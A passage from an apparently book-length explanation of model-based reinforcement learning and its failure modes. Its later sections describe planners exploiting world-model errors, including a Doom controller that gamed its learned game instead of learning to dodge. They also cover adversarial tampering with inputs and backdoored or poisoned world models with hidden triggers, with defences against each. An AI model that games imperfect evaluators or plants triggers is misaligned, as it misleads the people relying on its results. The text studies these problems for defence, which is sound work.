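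Wu and colleagues do not let the training of the actor and critic change the world model. If they did, the model's predictions would become wrong and too optimistic, because predicting better results is the easiest way to raise the imagined return.

The finished policy chooses actions without rollouts, so it doesn't predict their consequences. It still needs the model's encoder and recurrent memory, because the actor takes the model's internal state as its input. People can run the model separately to see where it predicts the actor's actions will lead. When Wu and colleagues did this with a robot arm, one imagined sequence showed an orange ball turning into a green one.

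MuZero combines the two approaches. It searches with its model during training and trains a policy network on the results. After training, its operators can decide whether to keep using the search.

### Cooling a data centre

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues at Google (2018) let an agent regulate the temperature and airflow on the server floor of a large data centre, using a model learned from a few hours of experiments. Engineers were already using model-predictive control to cool buildings, but mostly with models based on physics and past records. Dozens of air handling units cool the server floor by blowing air past cold water, and each unit has an adjustable fan speed and water valve. The existing controllers each regulated the air leaving a single unit, so some units could end up nearly idle while others ran at full capacity.

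The agent's simple world model predicted temperatures and air pressures as a weighted sum of measurements, fan and valve settings, and conditions outside the agent's control, such as the servers' power use. It used data from the last five steps, each 30 seconds long. The real system is not linear, but a linear model was close enough within the normal operating range. The engineers also used the building's layout to restrict the model, so that its prediction for each sensor depended only on nearby units.

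The agent spent three hours making small random changes to the fans and valves to learn the weights. It kept each setting within a safe range taken from past records, and a second limit prevented abrupt changes. Once it took control of the floor, it chose about 1,200 settings every 30 seconds and applied only those for the next step. It chose them to minimise an objective with two parts, the squared distance of temperatures and pressures from their targets and the use of fans and water. In one run the engineers changed the target temperature, and the floor reached the new value quickly with little overshoot. A policy trained in imagination for the old target would normally need more training to do this, unless the target had been one of its inputs.

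Lazic and colleagues compared three models, each of which controlled the floor for about a day:

| Training data for the model | Average cost of power and water |
|---|---|
| 3 hours of random changes | 110.2 |
| 1 week of records from the old controllers | 117.9 |
| 3 hours in which the agent always took the action that looked best | 140.4 |

The week of records contained 56 times as much data but produced the worse controller. The old controllers had kept the air temperature a fixed amount above the water temperature, so a model trained on the records could learn this rule instead of what the valves do. This problem is related to the one with the relief valve in the previous section, but it affected a real plant.

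The costs in the table cover only the times and places where temperature and pressure were close to their targets. Over all the data, the first two models had almost equal costs, at 115.9 and 116.6, but the second missed its targets more often. Since the weather and the load on the servers differed from day to day, the first model's advantage over the second is less certain than the advantage of both over the third.

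The agent kept learning while it controlled the floor, but it updated its model only when its prediction error was more than twice the usual. Otherwise, data from long hours of steady operation would have outweighed the more informative data from the exploration phase.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) gives the saving against the old controllers as 17.9 per cent and calls the result rigorously documented. Google's better-known claim, that a neural network's recommendations cut cooling energy by 40 per cent in 2016, drew criticism because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it.

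Later trials fall in a similar range. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Mankowitz, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 per cent in live experiments at two commercial sites. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2025) cites savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a production data centre, from reinforcement learning on recorded data. These figures support using reinforcement learning for cooling, but they do not isolate the contribution of a learned world model, and the baselines differ from site to site. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers who build predictive models of data centres rarely connect forecast accuracy to the energy actually saved.

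### Robots that learned by doing

DayDreamer moved the Dreamer agent from simulation to physical robots in 2022. Wu and colleagues trained it on four robots with the same settings, without a simulator or human demonstrations. They compared it with model-free methods trained on the same robots.

| Robot and task | Practice | Dreamer's result | Model-free methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, four legs: roll over, stand up, walk | 1 hour | Walked at the required speed | SAC rolled over but never stood |
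| UR5 arm: move balls to another bin | 8 hours | 2.5 balls a minute, approaching a human with a joystick | Rainbow and PPO dropped balls back into the same bin |
| XArm, a cheaper arm: move a soft object between bins | 10 hours | 3.1 objects a minute, about human level | Rainbow dropped the object back into the same bin |
| Sphero, on wheels: drive to a goal by camera | 2 hours | Reached the goal and stayed near it | DrQ-v2 did about as well |

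One hour at 20 actions a second is 72,000 actions, a tiny fraction of MuZero's training on each Atari game. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but the gap explains why robot researchers took an interest. A world model did not always help, since a good model-free method did about as well on the wheeled robot. The walking result comes from a single training run.

People still had to carry the walking robot back when it reached the end of the floor, and a filter removed rapid motor commands that could have damaged the robot. They also tied the soft object to the XArm's gripper with a string so that it would get stuck in corners less often, and the agent learned to pull the object out of a corner by the string. Many hours of practice also wear out the hardware, and Wu and colleagues warn that the robots may need repairs.

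The agents kept learning, so they could recover when conditions changed. After the walking robot had trained for an hour, the researchers began knocking it over with a pole. Within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and get up quickly after hard ones. The XArm had trained after sunset, and its performance collapsed when the rising sun cast bright streaks across the camera image. It recovered in about five hours, which is faster than learning from scratch, but a delay that long every morning would be impractical in a warehouse.

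*MoDem-V2* (Lancaster, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) used replanning instead. A Franka robot arm with three cameras chose a new action 12.5 times a second. It learned to push an object across a table, push one up a slope, lift a juice container out of a bin, and turn a water bottle upright in a robotic hand. The world model has no decoder and resembles TD-MPC2's.

The planner scores its candidate sequences and gives each one a weight of e^(τ × score), so a larger τ gives the best sequences a larger share of the total weight. With τ = 0.5, a sequence that scores two points more than another gets 2.7 times the weight. The planner then centres its next search on the weighted average of the sequences.

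An earlier version, MoDem, used almost the same planner and worked well in simulation. On the real arm, it pushed so hard against the slope that it triggered a safety fault within its first two practice episodes. It was choosing from all possible actions, but its model had been trained only on data close to ten human demonstrations. The new version begins by imitating the demonstrations and gradually lets the planner choose more of the actions. The planner samples candidate plans near the imitated policy and lowers the scores of those whose value estimates vary across several critics. Within about two hours of practice, the new version clearly outperformed the imitated policy.

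Lancaster and colleagues also had to build ways to reset the task and score each attempt, which a game does automatically. In the table task, two retractor reels pulled the object back to its starting place after each attempt. On the slope, gravity returned it. A program scored each attempt by checking whether the green object covered the red goal area in the camera image. They note that their method needs a task that someone can reset in this way, and many tasks outside a laboratory can't be.

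### Video compression: competing with past results

The first use of MuZero itself outside research, also in 2022, was to compress videos for YouTube. A video encoder gives each frame a number from 0 to 255, the quantisation parameter, which sets how strongly to compress it. Lower numbers give a better picture but use more data. The whole video has to fit a target bitrate (the amount of data per second), so if the encoder uses more data on a quiet opening, it has less left for the action later.

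Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022), in *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, treated rate control as a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises a return while keeping another quantity below a limit. The usual method subtracts a penalty from the reward when that quantity exceeds the limit. They tried this and could not get acceptable results, because the right size of penalty differs for every video and target.

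They replaced the penalty with a comparison against the agent's own past results. For each combination of video and target, the program keeps a running average of the agent's picture quality and of how far it overshot the target. A new attempt earns +1 for beating this average, −1 for falling short of it and 0 for a tie. If both the average and the new attempt are within the target, the one with better picture quality wins. Otherwise, the one with the smaller overshoot wins.

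Suppose the target is 512 kilobits per second and the agent's past attempts exceeded it by 20 on average. An attempt that exceeds the target by 5 earns +1, even if the picture is worse. Later, when the average is within the target, an attempt that exceeds the target by 1 earns −1, however good the picture looks. The agent therefore learns to put staying within the target ahead of improving the picture. Each attempt also updates the average, so the standard rises as the agent improves and stays close to its current level without a separate opponent.

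The agent trained on 20,000 short clips, with 200 simulations of tree search for each frame. In the final test, on 3,062 five-second clips, it chose settings using only the policy network because searching for every frame would have taken too long. For the same picture quality, the basic agent needed 4.72 per cent less data than the standard encoder's rule. A variant that was also rewarded for using less data needed 6.28 per cent less, and it exceeded the target on 16 per cent of the test cases, compared with 64 per cent for the standard rule.

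The size of the saving depends on the measure of quality. The 6.28 per cent figure is for PSNR, which measures pixel errors and which the agent was trained to improve. On VMAF, which is designed to track how good a video looks to viewers, the same variant saved only 1.88 per cent, so much of the gain was specific to the measure in the agent's reward.

DeepMind's *MuZero’s first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports an average saving of 4 per cent on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. YouTube is a real product with real users, but the environment still has much in common with a game, since the encoder can compress the same clip again from the beginning and a bad attempt harms nobody. The method relies on these repeated attempts, because the agent has to encode each clip several times at each target before its average is a useful score to beat.

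### Dreamer 4 and other recent systems

Dreamer 4 (2025) learned Minecraft from recordings, without collecting any experience of its own. Hafner and colleagues train it in three phases. First, the world model learns to predict video from 2,541 hours of recorded play. Second, the agent learns to imitate the players' actions and to predict rewards for 20 tasks. Third, it improves its policy on imagined rollouts while the world model stays fixed. The training loss in this phase penalizes straying from the imitated policy, which keeps the agent close to what the players did.

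Half of the training mix used by Hafner and colleagues consists of recorded sequences in which a player completes one of the tasks. They excluded this half when training the world model to make predictions, because the model would otherwise predict success too often.

Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 one-hour episodes, a task that takes experienced human players about 20 minutes on average. It made an iron pickaxe, the last tool needed before diamonds, in 29 per cent of episodes. An agent that was built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3 and imitated the same players, but had no world model, made one in 11 per cent. Practice inside the world model helped most with the hardest steps. During these tests the agent followed a fixed list of subtasks that the researchers had written, so it did not have to work out the order.

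The world model is better than one would expect from the diamond figure. A person playing inside it, with the model generating every frame, could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. However, Dreamer 4's model generates each frame from only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed into others. In a version trained on robot videos, people could steer a generated robot arm to pick things up and turn over a bowl. No policy trained in that version has controlled a real arm in the published experiments, so the robot results test only the model's predictions.

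According to *Reinforcement Learning*, this kind of model is slower to sample from than the models of earlier Dreamer agents, but accurate enough to train a policy without mixing in any real experience.

Newer work on physical robots includes V-JEPA 2-AC, which plans with predicted features. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents DayDreamer and V-JEPA 2 as examples of two different approaches to robot learning. WorldPlanner (2025), listed in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), takes a third approach, combining MuZero-style tree search with model-predictive control in a model that predicts images. Physical tests do not always show what the world model contributed. In the LeWAM trials described earlier, for example, the policy chose its actions without planning.

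### Clicks, commands and simulated websites

An agent that uses a computer faces the same choice between planning and practice. Its observations are web pages or the output of commands, and its actions are clicks and keystrokes. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about software, so they can often predict what a button does on an unfamiliar site. *Reinforcement Learning* compares Dreamer 4's training to that of a large language model, which also learns from a huge body of recordings and then improves by training on generated sequences. In a language model, though, the policy and the world model are the same network. Most language-model agents act without using that network to predict consequences, so their results reveal little about planning with a world model.

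WebDreamer (2024) uses a language model as a world model for web browsing. Before it clicks, it has the language model describe what each candidate action would probably lead to, scores the descriptions, and takes the action with the best score. It then observes the real page and repeats the process. This is model-predictive control with sentences in place of hidden states. The tests included live websites and copies hosted for research.

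On a live site, predicting what a button will do is safer than clicking it to find out, because clicking "Place order" places a real order. But the prediction can only draw on what the page shows. Whether "Delete" moves a file to a recycle bin or destroys it may depend on a server setting that the agent cannot see, and a language model will predict the more common result.

DreamGym (2025) does the equivalent of training in imagination, using a language model as the environment. The model receives the agent's action, reasons about what would follow, and returns the next observation and a reward, so the agent can practise many times without loading a real page. The tests of the trained agents used research environments, such as a simulated shop and hosted copies of websites, so they do not show how the agents would perform on a company's live systems. Since the same kind of model produces both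 the observations and the reward, an agent could also learn to earn reward in the simulator through actions that would not work on a real site.

"Code world model" can mean two things. Meta's Code World Model (2025) is a language model trained partly on records of running Python programs, so it can predict how each line changes the program's variables. In other projects, a language model writes an ordinary program that acts as the world model, and a planner runs it. People can read and correct such a program much more easily than the weights of a neural network. The program also gives the same output every time for the same input, but it covers only the rules the language model wrote into it.

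Unlike robots, software agents can often try an action on a copy of the real environment. A developer can copy a file system, run the real command on the copy and look at the result, which is more reliable than predicting it. A learned world model is most useful where no such copy exists, as with someone else's website or a database that other people are using, and errors are also hardest to undo in those environments.

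### Companies with a general agent in mind

David Silver, a leading researcher behind AlphaGo and MuZero, has left Google DeepMind to start a company called Ineffable Intelligence, Kahn (2026) reported in January in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) announced an investment in April. The venture firm Sequoia also has a financial stake in the company. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sequoia partners Huang and Lin describe the company's announced aim as a "superlearner" that would discover all knowledge through its own experience, from basic movements to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pre-training.

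The published experiments give this plan mixed support. DayDreamer's robots learned from scratch within hours, but only on narrow tasks and with people standing by. MoDem-V2 needed ten demonstrations to practise safely, and Dreamer 4 needed 2,541 hours of human play. An agent without any pre-training would make many mistakes early on, which suggests starting it in simulators or in environments where mistakes do little harm. It would also need a reward for everything it is supposed to learn, and Silver and Sutton have proposed taking these rewards from measurements in the environment.

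Oak Lab, Sutton's company with Khurram Javed, has a similar aim. Its founders' public argument for such agents relies largely on the big world hypothesis, which does not demonstrate that one works.

AMI Labs, which Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, starts with the world model. LeCun has long argued for joint-embedding models and for agents that use them to plan at every step, subject to built-in guardrail objectives. The best-known published system of this kind is Meta's V-JEPA 2.

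## How planning exploits errors in the world model

Every learned world model has errors, which lead it to overestimate the returns of some plans and underestimate those of others. If an agent chose plans at random, these errors would roughly cancel out over many choices. But a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return. A plan can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its return, and the planner cannot distinguish between the two. Researchers use the term "model exploitation" for cases where the planner chooses a plan because of such an error. This requires no intention, since it results from taking the highest of several uncertain estimates.

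### Why the winning plan looks too good

Suppose a planner compares plans that would all earn the same return in reality, and the model's estimate for each plan has an independent error drawn from the same normal distribution with mean zero. Although each estimate is right on average, the highest one is too high by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans, 2.5 with 100, 3.2 with 1,000 and 4.9 with a million.

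Suppose every plan is really worth 40 and the model's errors have a standard deviation, s, of 5. The chance that the model overestimates a given plan by more than 3s is about 0.135 per cent, but the chance that it does so for at least one of 1,000 plans is 1 − 0.99865^1000, or about 74 per cent, and the planner then picks such a plan. The best of 10 plans appears to be worth about 48 and the best of 1,000 about 56, although both are really worth 40.

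When all plans are equally good, the only harm is that the chosen plan turns out worse than predicted. But the planner can pass over a better plan when the model predicts some plans more accurately than others. Suppose the planner also has 10 familiar plans, each worth 50, with an s of only 1. The best of these will appear to be worth about 51.5, while the best unfamiliar plan will appear to be worth about 56. The planner will therefore nearly always choose an unfamiliar plan and get 40 instead of 50. It would have done better with a smaller search that covered only the familiar plans.

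In practice, errors are not independent. Similar plans lead through similar situations, so the model's predictions for them tend to be wrong in similar ways, and 1,000 variations on one plan may contain only a handful of separate errors. An error that affects all plans equally does no harm, because it leaves their ranking unchanged. However, most planners sample more than once. Model-predictive control searches again near the best plans, and training in imagination adjusts the policy thousands of times towards higher predicted returns, so both keep moving towards behaviour whose returns the model overestimates. MuZero has some protection, because its search averages many simulations and favours actions that its policy already rates as likely.

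Replanning limits the damage from a bad plan, but the agent still takes the plan's first action, as when the first MoDem planner pushed too hard against the slope. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that a policy trained in imagination can keep the model's biases even after it stops using the model.

### How errors grow over a rollout

A long rollout can go wrong even if the planner considers only one plan. The model uses each prediction as the input for the next, so it carries its errors forward. A simple rule describes this:

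next error = g × present error + e

Here e is the new error that the model adds at each step, and g is the factor by which the system multiplies any existing error at each step. Suppose a model of a robot arm adds a new error of 1 millimetre at each step. If g is 1, the errors add up to 10 millimetres after 10 steps and 50 after 50. If g is 1.1, the total is 16 millimetres after 10 steps and more than a metre after 50. If g is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10 millimetres. An example of a system with g below 1 is a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom wherever it starts, and one with g above 1 is a pencil balanced on its tip, where any small tilt grows.

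In practice e also grows, because a wrong prediction can take the rollout into situations missing from the training data. Liu, Peng and colleagues, in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, show a rollout in which the real and predicted rewards are 0.04 apart at the start and 1.30 apart by the last frame, where one is 1.64 and the other 0.34.

Long rollouts also make selection errors worse. If the predicted reward at each step has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the error in the total over 16 steps has a standard deviation of 4. The highest-scoring of 1,000 equally good plans then has a predicted total about 13 points too high.

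*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) puts the two problems into one theory, for environments with finitely many states and actions. It defines a model as exploitable if the model ranks some pair of policies in the reverse of their true order. If the agent can vary its policy continuously, such a pair always exists, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. The result still holds if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best.

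This sounds worse than it is, because the two policies may differ by a negligible amount and a planner may never have to choose between them. The paper therefore also asks when large reversals are impossible. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no reversal can exceed ε as long as the effective horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), is at most

H = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

δ is the largest share of probability that the model gives to wrong outcomes for any state and action. A reversal exceeds ε only if the model's choice is better than the alternative by more than ε in the model and worse by more than ε in reality. If ε is 1, the most reward an agent can earn in one step, the safe horizon is 11 steps when δ is 0.01 and 101 steps when δ is 0.0001. A model that is a hundred times more accurate therefore allows planning only about nine times as far ahead. MuZero's discount factor for Atari, 0.997,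 corresponds to a horizon of 333 steps, which would need a δ of about 0.000009.

No one can check that figure for a real plant or road, because δ covers every state and action, including those that nobody has tried. The formula also describes the worst case, and model errors do less harm in most tasks. It is more useful as a guide to how quickly the effect of model error grows with the planning horizon.

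### An agent that cheated in its own game

The classic demonstration came from Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*. They used a task from the video game Doom in which the player must dodge fireballs shot by monsters across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded an agent moving at random in a game. They used the recordings to train one network to compress each image and another to predict the next compressed image and whether the agent would die. The two networks formed a learned copy of the game. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this copy, keeping the versions that survived longest.

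In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some rollouts, kept the monsters in the learned game from shooting at all. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move so as to make it disappear. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller also had access to the model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the internal state of the game engine.

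To counter this, they made the learned game less predictable by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how widely the model's random draws spread around the most likely outcome. A trick that works once works almost every time at a low temperature but often fails at a higher one, so the controller has to learn to dodge instead.

| Temperature in training | Steps survived in the learned game | Steps survived in the real game |
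|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moves at random survives for 210 steps in the real game. The controller with an almost perfect score in the learned game was therefore no better than random movement in the real one, and the two controllers that did worst in the real game had the highest scores in the learned one. Anyone who used the learned game for both training and testing would have chosen the wrong controller. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the case, describes such an agent as optimizing "against the quirks of a neural network".

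A higher temperature does not correct the model's errors, and raising it too far makes the agent perform worse again. Only tests in the real game showed that 1.15 was a better setting than 0.50 or 1.30. Such tests are harmless in Doom, but on a physical machine each one could break something. Even at the best setting, survival times varied widely, with a standard deviation of 556 steps.

Exploitation is harder to measure in later control experiments, because a poor result can have other causes. Liu and colleagues compared several agents on simulated robot tasks after a million steps of practice. In Finger Spin, where a finger has to keep an object spinning, DreamerV3 scored 401, while the model-free method DrQ-v2 scored 847. The researchers suspect that world models have trouble with such fast, precise movements. Exploitation could explain that trouble, but so could a model that is too vague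 to be useful.

### When a more accurate model gives a worse policy

Making the model more accurate may not solve the problem. Training usually reduces the average prediction error over the recorded data, but planning needs the model to rank candidate plans correctly. Researchers call this gap objective mismatch.

Suppose three plans are really worth 10, 9 and 5. One model predicts 5, 4 and 0. Its mean squared error is 25, but a planner using it would still choose the best plan. Another model predicts 9, 10 and 5. Its mean squared error is only 0.67, but the planner would choose the second-best plan. The model with the lower average error therefore leads to the worse decision.

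Zhaohui Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, measured the mismatch in a simulated navigation task. A robot crosses a 10-metre-wide arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, which it detects with 32 beams of lidar (distance measurement by laser). Wang trained four world models on the same 200 episodes, then ran each with the same planner for 200 test episodes. The planner compares 50 action sequences of ten steps each.

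| World model | Prediction error over ten steps | Episodes with a collision | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model, similar to Dreamer's | 0.72 | 12% | −1.97 |
| Ensemble of three models | 0.90 | 38% | −4.49 |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.18 | 18% | −2.54 |
| Learned network without physics | 1.47 | 14% | −2.15 |

The ensemble predicted better than the plain learned network, but planning with it led to collisions almost three times as often. The other three models performed about equally well, although the largest prediction error was twice the smallest. When Wang increased the plain network's training set from 25 to 400 episodes, its error fell from 3.42 to 1.01, but its collision rate fell only from 16 to 14 per cent.

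Wang attributes this to relevant information that the robot cannot see, which tends to shift the predictions for all plans in the same direction. The model's error is then large but mostly the same across plans, like that of the first model in the example above. This explanation doesn't account for the ensemble, whose three members are copies of the physics-based model. The robot collided in only 18 per cent of episodes when it planned with that model. Wang also limits the claim to tasks with hidden information and sharp boundaries between success and failure. In tasks where the agent sees everything and small changes have small effects, accuracy and good planning do go together.

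Wang tried twice to train the model to rank plans correctly. In the first attempt, the model learned to predict the same future for every action, which satisfied the training objective without ranking anything. The second attempt compared the model's ranking with real outcomes. The model's prediction error rose more than eightfold, and its top-ranked action still differed from the best one 94 per cent of the time, though missing the best one may make little difference when many candidates are similar. MuZero avoids some of the mismatch by training its model on reward, value and policy, but such a model may never represent a hazard that does not affect them.

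### Ensembles, short rollouts and penalties

Most remedies are designed to keep the planner away from predictions that are likely to be wrong, so they need an estimate of how unreliable the model's predictions are in a given situation. The usual method is to train an ensemble, a set of models that learn the same task from different random starting weights, and measure how much their predictions differ. The differences tend to be larger where the models have less data.

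Suppose five models of the workshop machine predict that a familiar action will produce 9.9, 10.1, 10.0, 9.8 and 10.2 parts, with a variance of 0.025. For an unfamiliar action they predict 4, 12, 7, 15 and 10 parts, with a variance of 18.3. The agent can use the variance as its measure of uncertainty, u.

Averaging the predictions also helps. If the five models made independent errors, the error of their average would be smaller by a factor of √5, and the best of 1,000 plans would look too good by about 1.4 s instead of 3.2 s. But the models learn from the same data, so they share many errors. Five models trained on the log of the plant operators described earlier would all predict that opening the relief valve causes danger. They would agree closely, so u would be low and would not reveal that the data is misleading, although it can reveal where data is missing.

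A second remedy limits the length of rollouts. MBPO (model-based policy optimization), which Michael Janner and colleagues introduced in 2019, starts each rollout from a situation the agent encountered in the real environment and predicts only a few steps from there. A model-free method then learns from these short rollouts. Errors have little time to grow, and the agent still gets many imagined steps for each real one. But the agent has to estimate all reward after the last step with its value function, which can have errors of its own. Short rollouts also don't prevent mistakes in the first step, such as predicting a clear path through a glass door.

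MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization), from 2020, was designed for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot check their predictions by trying them. It subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward:

adjusted reward = r − λu

The designer chooses λ, which sets how strongly uncertainty counts against an action. In the earlier example, the best unfamiliar plan had an estimated value of 56.2 and the best familiar one 51.5. Suppose u for each whole plan equals the standard deviation of its error, which is 5 for the unfamiliar plan and 1 for the familiar one. With λ = 1, the adjusted values are 51.2 and 50.5, so the planner still wrongly chooses the unfamiliar plan. It switches to the familiar plan when λ exceeds about 1.2. With λ = 2, for example, the adjusted values are 46.2 and 49.5.

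But if the unfamiliar plans had really been worth 60, the same penalty could have kept the agent from finding out. MOReL, another method from 2020, is stricter. It divides situations into known and unknown, and ends any rollout that enters an unknown one with a large penalty. Both methods make an agent stick to what its data cover, and doing so is only as safe as the recorded behavior.

A filter removes unreliable rollouts from training instead of changing their rewards. Liu and colleagues added one to DreamerV3, using an ensemble of five small networks to estimate uncertainty. Uncertainty normally rises as a rollout gets longer, so a single threshold would mostly flag the later steps. Their program therefore keeps a separate running average of uncertainty for each step and flags a step if its uncertainty is more than two standard deviations above that average. It discards a rollout if at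 least a quarter of its steps are flagged, or four steps in a rollout of 16.

They tested this on motorway driving in the simulator CARLA, together with a bonus that rewards the agent for exploring uncertain situations. After 100,000 training steps, the agent earned a reward of 476 and drove 502 metres on average, compared with 375 and 391 metres for the unmodified DreamerV3. Each addition also improved on DreamerV3 when used alone, so unreliable rollouts had probably been harming the policy.

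However, the measure of crash intensity rose from 2,449 to 3,064 with the filter. If that measure is a total over the whole drive, the longer distance explains the increase, because the intensity per metre is about 6 for both agents. In that case, the filter made the agent more successful but no safer. The filter also compares each rollout with the recent average, so if most of the model's predictions are poor, it keeps poor rollouts because they are close to that average.

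### When uncertainty misses the danger

All these methods measure how little the model knows, not how dangerous a situation is. Driving towards a wall is dangerous but easy to predict, while crossing an empty square that the agent has never visited is uncertain but probably harmless. Designers still often use uncertainty as a warning of danger because they can get it from the model without defining any hazards.

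Wang tested this in the same navigation task. The planner chose the sequence that brought the robot closest to its goal, with a small penalty for large movements and another of λ times a measure of risk. Wang varied the measure of risk but kept the same world model and planner. Without a risk penalty, 26 per cent of episodes ended in a collision. With model uncertainty as the measure, the rate rose to 30 per cent at λ = 1 and 34 per cent at λ = 5.

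Over about 50,000 situations, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108. Near moving obstacles it was slightly negative, at −0.06. A moving obstacle's path is easy to predict once the lidar has detected it, so the models' predictions agree. Their predictions differed more in open areas, where they had little training data. According to Wang, the penalty therefore pushed the robot out of open space and into narrow gaps that it could predict well.

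Wang then replaced uncertainty with a small neural network that predicts collisions. It takes the robot's state and action and returns the probability that the next step ends in a collision. Its training data were about 50,000 state–action pairs from past episodes, each labelled with what happened next. The planner added up these probabilities along each predicted sequence. At λ = 5, collisions fell from 26 to 14 per cent. (Wang describes this as an order of magnitude, but it is closer to half.)

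Two simpler measures did better still. The collision rate was 11 per cent with the predicted time until an obstacle came too close, and 1 per cent with the smallest distance to any obstacle. Wang calculated both from the obstacle positions the robot currently observed, so they amount to a rule to keep away from anything the sensor detects. This rule works well for solid obstacles but can't help with hazards that a distance sensor doesn't register, such as a wet floor.

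The rise from 26 to 34 per cent in the uncertainty result is 16 extra collisions in 200 episodes, which could partly be chance. The difference between uncertainty and the collision predictor is much clearer. The 26 per cent baseline also matches none of the rates in Wang's comparison of four models, and the paper does not specify which model produced it.

The predictor's inputs are the robot's position, direction and speed, and the action. They don't include the positions of the obstacles, which change in every episode, so it is hard to see how the predictor could tell a dangerous situation from a safe one so well. Someone should repeat the experiment, preferably on a physical robot, before anyone relies on its exact numbers.

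Even so, the study suggests that a penalty such as MOPO's cannot replace an estimate of harm. It does not show that the penalty fails at its intended purpose, which is to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the model. Wang recommends checking any proposed warning signal against recorded accidents before using it, and rejecting it if the correlation is below 0.3. The check takes little work, but both it and the collision predictor need a record of accidents. In Wang's simulator, each episode could supply one collision without real damage.

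### Errors planted by an attacker

The errors described so far are accidental, and the planner finds them because they look rewarding. An attacker can choose where the errors are by tampering with the sensor readings, the model, or its training data.

Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, studied the first route on four trained world models, including NVIDIA's large model Cosmos 3. They made small changes to the input images without changing the real situation. Some changes caused the model to encode a situation different from the real one, and others altered the predicted effects of actions. All four models were vulnerable to the first kind of change, and three to the second.

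Rathbun and colleagues also measured the effect on decisions for three of the models. Planning succeeded less often, by an amount that depended on the model and task. In another test, they had a world model compare two action sequences, one suited to the real situation and one suited to the false one. With tampered images, it rated the wrong sequence higher in 63 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the task. Tampering can therefore also produce wrong results when a company uses a world model to check a policy before release. For Cosmos 3, they measured only the change in predictions, not any effect on a robot. Their attempts to corrupt a policy during training were inconclusive.

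The weak point was the encoder. If it gives two different situations the same internal state, even a perfect predictor cannot distinguish them. Rathbun and colleagues confirmed this by training the predictor on tampered data, which barely helped and made normal performance worse. Retraining the encoder to give tampered images nearly the same internal state as the originals worked much better, reducing the rate of wrong rankings to between 7 and 15 per cent. Protection was weaker for Cosmos 3 and for the most complicated simulated task.

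The second route matters more as models become too expensive for most users to train. *When the World Lies* (2026) considers an attacker who alters a world model before releasing it to others. The users still control the task, their own data and their tests. The altered model behaved normally until a trigger appeared, then misdirected the agent, whether the agent planned with the model or had learned its policy in imagination. Common defences weakened the effect but did not fully remove it. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, adds that such a model can look accurate on average and fail only in situations where safety depends on it. If developers use the model to generate training data, the fault can also spread to policies that were never exposed to the original attack.

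Some of the published evidence comes from much smaller stand-ins for world models. *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) used a small, untrained recurrent network with random weights to test whether one tampered observation keeps affecting later predictions. The disturbance was 2.26 times as large as in a network without memory at the first step, but only 0.02 times as large by the fifth. The total reward over 30 steps changed by about 0.2 per cent.

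In a variant with random draws, similar in structure to Dreamer's model, the first-step figure was 0.65. It was about 0.03 in a real DreamerV3 network, which Parmar took from a debugging run and fed with artificial observations. The result depends heavily on the network, and the 0.03 figure is little evidence of how large the effect is in a working system. It also doesn't show that the effect is harmless, because a network with small random weights forgets quickly, whereas training makes a world model retain what it has observed, which could include a false observation.

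The experiments by Rathbun and colleagues are stronger evidence because they used trained models and measured the resulting decisions. But the researchers assumed an attacker with full access to the model's weights, so the results don't show how well an attacker without that access would do.

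## Gathering experience where mistakes cannot be undone

Most defences against model exploitation keep an agent close to what its data already cover. This stops the agent from relying on bad predictions, but also from collecting the data that would improve them. An agent in the workshop that has always cut at one speed has no data on whether a higher speed would make more parts or shatter the tool. To find out, it has to explore, which means trying an action whose result it does not know. If the tool shatters, the damage is permanent, and the agent may be unable to learn anything more.

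### Why learning guarantees assume recovery

Proofs that an agent will learn to act well usually assume that the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can get back to any situation, whatever it has done. Each mistake then loses a limited amount of reward, and theorists can bound the agent's regret, which is the reward the best policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned.

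Regret bounds are impossible for environments in general because some contain traps, as Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Suppose a robot faces two identical doors. Behind one it will earn 1 point at every step forever, and behind the other is a pit where it will earn nothing forever. A robot that always goes left earns every possible point if the pit is on the right and nothing if the pit is on the left. If it tosses a coin, it loses half of the possible reward on average in both cases. More computing power would not help, because the robot can only learn where the pit is by going through a door, and it cannot undo that choice.

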